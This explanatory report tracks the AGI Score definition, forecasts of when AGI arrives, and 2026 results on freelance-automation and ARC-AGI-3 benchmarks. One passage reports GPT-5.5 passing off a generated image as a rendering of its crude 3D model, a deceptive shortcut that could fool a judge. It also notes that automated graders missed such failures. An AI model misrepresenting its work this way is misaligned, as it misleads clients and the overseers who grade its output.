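The two figures are compatible because the AGI Score gives credit for each ability separately, while a freelance project fails if any important part of it is unacceptable. If a project has eight parts and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole project only 43% of the time. Many of the projects also require good vision and skilled use of design software, and GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing. Hendrycks and his co-authors had identified poor visual reasoning as an obstacle for agents that work on a computer. The low automation rate fits that diagnosis, though one model's results can't confirm it.

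The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best result had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The testers also gave the newer agents better software, including a second AI that reviewed the work and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Even so, a sixfold increase in about eight months is large, and the AGI Score was not designed to predict it.

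One of GPT-5.5's failures looks like a capability contortion. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. A judge who looked only at the picture could have been fooled.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges often miss problems like this. It built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions about older models. The judge then passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had accepted 6.3%. Although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order, its leniency is a good reason to keep people involved in grading the AGI Score too, despite the cost and the disagreements.

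High scores on the index would not prove that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to work out what needs doing and remember what happened last month. The index therefore leaves out much of the long-term learning that Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the biggest gap in current AI.

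Epoch AI has tried to get closer to ordinary employment by testing models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background information themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. This is much higher than any result on the Remote Labor Index, but Epoch AI gives partial credit, so a 65% average doesn't mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks.

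## What the score implies about when AGI arrives

### What Hendrycks and his co-authors have predicted

When Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition in October 2025, they wrote that a score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year" because several hard problems remained. They listed abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, spatial memory, hallucination and continual learning (long-term memory storage). They gave no forecast beyond October 2026.

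Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, wrote "AGI's Last Bottlenecks" with Laura Hiscott. In that article, he gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note on the article, he repeated these odds and wrote that the latest models had increased his confidence in them.

A model that scores above 95% must earn more than half the marks in every ability, so Khoja's forecast assumes that someone will at least partly solve the memory problem.

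The article states that its opinions are Khoja's and not necessarily those of the definition's other authors. The odds therefore can't be attributed to Hendrycks, even though he gave substantial input to the draft.

Hendrycks's statements in his own name are less specific. In June 2025 he debated Gary Marcus and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for the "AI 2027" scenario, on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025). According to the programme's description, Kokotajlo predicted AGI by 2028 from trends in computing power, and Marcus argued that AI still hadn't solved basic problems from his research in 2001. Hendrycks argued that people had only years, not decades, to prevent a catastrophe. In Schmidt Sciences' undated profile of him, *Community Perspective*, he recalled that AI systems could once barely do arithmetic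 but had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024, and he warned that their abilities and risks "can change very quickly".

Neither statement gives a date for AGI. The warning about catastrophe doesn't imply one either, because Hendrycks and his co-authors think some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

### The argument of "AGI's Last Bottlenecks"

Khoja and Hiscott were responding partly to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that AGI was about a decade away. They expect it much sooner, because they think most of the missing abilities require only the kind of work that AI companies already do. They divide advances into three sizes:

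- business as usual, meaning steady research and engineering;
- a standard breakthrough, on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024;
- a paradigm shift that reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers did. These are the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

They then consider each ability in which GPT-5 lost points. The table gives their main evidence and how large an advance they expect it will take to close each gap.

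| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Business as usual |
| Spatial memory | On MindCube, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
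| Hallucination | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of SimpleQA questions, and Claude models far fewer | Business as usual |
| Hearing and speech | Sesame AI, a start-up, had better voice models than the largest companies | Business as usual |
| Speed | GPT-5 was fast with text but slow with some images, sounds and computer tasks | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

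The argument is strongest for SPACE and MindCube, where newer models had clearly improved. If models kept improving at the pace they did in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, one would match the human average on SPACE by about mid-2026. MindCube tests whether a model can work out the layout of a scene from a few pictures. Epoch AI puts human performance at about 95% on a sample of MindCube questions, and at the same pace models would reach that level around autumn 2027.

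For hallucination and speech, Khoja and Hiscott instead argue that because some developers already had much better results than others, the rest might catch up by using known methods. But the Claude models hadn't matched people on SimpleQA, and matching Claude might not be enough to meet the AGI Score's 5% limit.

Their case on intuitive physics is weaker. They have no upward trend to cite, only the observation that progress in AI tends to improve many abilities at once. They acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun think a more fundamental advance may be needed.

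Khoja and Hiscott consider continual learning the most uncertain gap. They are optimistic mainly because leading AI companies are working on it. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing capability, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that a model might update its weights while working through its context, but these are plans and ideas rather than results. The first reasoning models are evidence that a breakthrough of this size can happen, but we can't tell from them how long the next one will take.

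### A straight-line projection

A simpler way to estimate a date is to assume that the AGI Score keeps rising as fast as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about 29 months later. The score rose by 30 points between the two models, or about 1.03 points a month.

- To reach 95%, a model needs 38 more points, which would take about 37 months, until September 2028.
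- To reach 100%, it needs 43 more points, which would take about 42 months, until early 2029.

The first date is close to Khoja's forecast, which gives even odds of passing 95% by the end of 2028. The match is weak support for the forecast, because a straight line fits any two points. It would take a third score to show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a broader measure of AI progress, suggests that the pace did change. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-4 came out before that change and GPT-5 after it, so the average rate of progress between them may not describe either period well.

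The projection also includes gains that can't happen again. GPT-5 earned 12 of its 30 extra points on tests that a text-only model couldn't attempt. Without those points, the rate falls to 0.62 points a month, and the score reaches 95% in September 2030, two years later than projected, and 100% in spring 2031. These dates are probably too pessimistic, since GPT-5 still has points to gain in vision and hearing.

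Projecting each ability separately gives a stranger result. The table covers the eight abilities in which GPT-5 fell short of full marks.

| Ability | Points gained since GPT-4 | Points still missing | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | 2029 |
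| Working memory | 2 | 6 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |

On this version, the total stops at 77% in 2032 because GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in the last three abilities, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The straight line for the total reaches 100% only if gains in other abilities make up for those 23 points, but each ability is worth at most 10 points.

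A forecast that AGI will never arrive isn't believable either. Four of the six missing points for memory retrieval depend on a single pass mark for hallucination, so one better model could gain all four at once. The two published scores contain too little information to predict when AGI will arrive, so any forecast has to rest on evidence about the individual gaps.

### What happened to the gaps in 2026

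Reasoning about unfamiliar problems improved the most. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had raised the record to just under 10%, about twenty times GPT-5.5's score, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

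ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

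The newest results, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December, show the same pattern.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the near-perfect result. The title's "AGI score" is the ARC-AGI-3 result, not the score Hendrycks and his co-authors defined. The software clearly mattered. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

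But the model mattered too. OpenAI had already turned on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling a score of just under 10% gives less than 30%, far below GPT-6 Astra's score with similar help.

It also seems fair to preserve a model's reasoning during a game when comparing it with people, who don't forget their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to win in the standard harness, and now reports both results.

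This jump would add little to the AGI Score. GPT-5 was missing only three points for reasoning: two for visual puzzles and one for the card-sorting test. A model that can work out the rules of a new game may well pass the card-sorting test, but ARC-AGI-3 is not a substitute for that test. Even if GPT-6 Astra earned all three points, those points alone would raise the total only from GPT-5's 57% to 60%.

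Progress on the other gaps is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro shortly after its release in November 2025 and found that it led on both text and vision. On some tests it beat models only weeks older by ten points or more, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The vision tests included navigation, mental visualisation and intuitive physics, so the results fit Khoja and Hiscott's expectation of rapid progress through ordinary engineering. But in July 2026 Epoch AI still described leading models as far below people on MindCube, based on a public leaderboard that may not include the newest models.

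OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. But the AGI Score measures speed on much shorter actions, such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. A model can finish long tasks faster than its predecessor and still be slower than a person at these actions.

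ARC-AGI-3 provides no evidence of the breakthrough in long-term memory that Khoja and Hiscott expected. Its harnesses help a model remember what happened earlier in a game, whereas the definition requires a model to remember new information after two days or a week of other experience. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best-paper prize with a system that records everything the model sees and does and lets the model search that record with code. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably call this a capability contortion, because the model looks up its past instead of learning from it.

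A new AGI Score would settle many of these questions. In August 2026, the project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety also runs an AI Dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI under this definition, alongside its benchmark of freelance work.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described GPT-6 Astra as AGI when it came out in September 2026. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition, challenged this the same day but didn't use the AGI Score in his reply.

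Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that, when playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote notes about objects, positions and rules in a kind of algebraic shorthand and used them to plan its moves. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world like these.

Marcus denied that success on the benchmark proved AGI, despite its name. He thought the main unknown was how robust the new ability was outside such games. He expected many failures in open-ended, real-world tasks and better results where answers are easy to check. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks on which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet in late 2024. He stressed that this was a very tentative first reaction, written before he could examine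 the model in detail.

ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI either. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so a perfect score can't show that a model would learn as well in a messier setting.

Under Hendrycks's definition, Brockman's claim would require evidence on all ten abilities, including recall after a week. Astra's results in games, mathematics and computer use don't provide that evidence, though they don't rule out the claim either. A model with no long-term memory would not meet the definition, however well it did on the other abilities.

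### Could AI automate its own research first?

AGI is only one of seven kinds of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues consider strategically important. Their list includes Self-Sustaining AI, Recursive AI and Replacement AI, along with three more:

- **Pandemic AI** can design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
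- **Superintelligence** greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every area.

The list doesn't predict when these systems will arrive. Some could arrive before AGI because they need great skill in a few areas rather than competence in all ten. For example, an AI wouldn't need to follow a musical rhythm to design a dangerous virus.

The same may be true of Recursive AI, which could do all AI research without human help. Much of AI research consists of reading, mathematics and programming, and GPT-5 already had full marks in the first two. Later models went much further in mathematics but could not earn more points for it. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and Faisal describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI also said GPT-5.6 Sol independently post-trained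 a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, is only part of the process that a Recursive AI would have to run.

Whether Recursive AI can come before AGI depends largely on memory. A research project can last for months, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that long context windows and similar workarounds fail over such periods. If they are right, Recursive AI may need the same breakthrough as AGI. But research produces code, experiment logs and written results, which an AI can read in a new session. If those records are good enough, AI could automate AI research while still scoring zero for long-term memory storage, and it might then find the memory breakthrough itself.

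"AI 2027", the scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, centers on automated AI research. In it, a leading AI company uses its own models to speed up its research. In 2027 the models become good enough to replace the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence follows soon after.

That is a higher standard than Khoja's, and an earlier date. The two aren't directly comparable, because the scenario describes one possible future, while Khoja gives odds for a public release and a score on a particular set of tests. But if AI does speed up research in this way, Khoja's date for even odds, the end of 2028, could be too late, since the same systems could work on vision, hallucination and continual learning.
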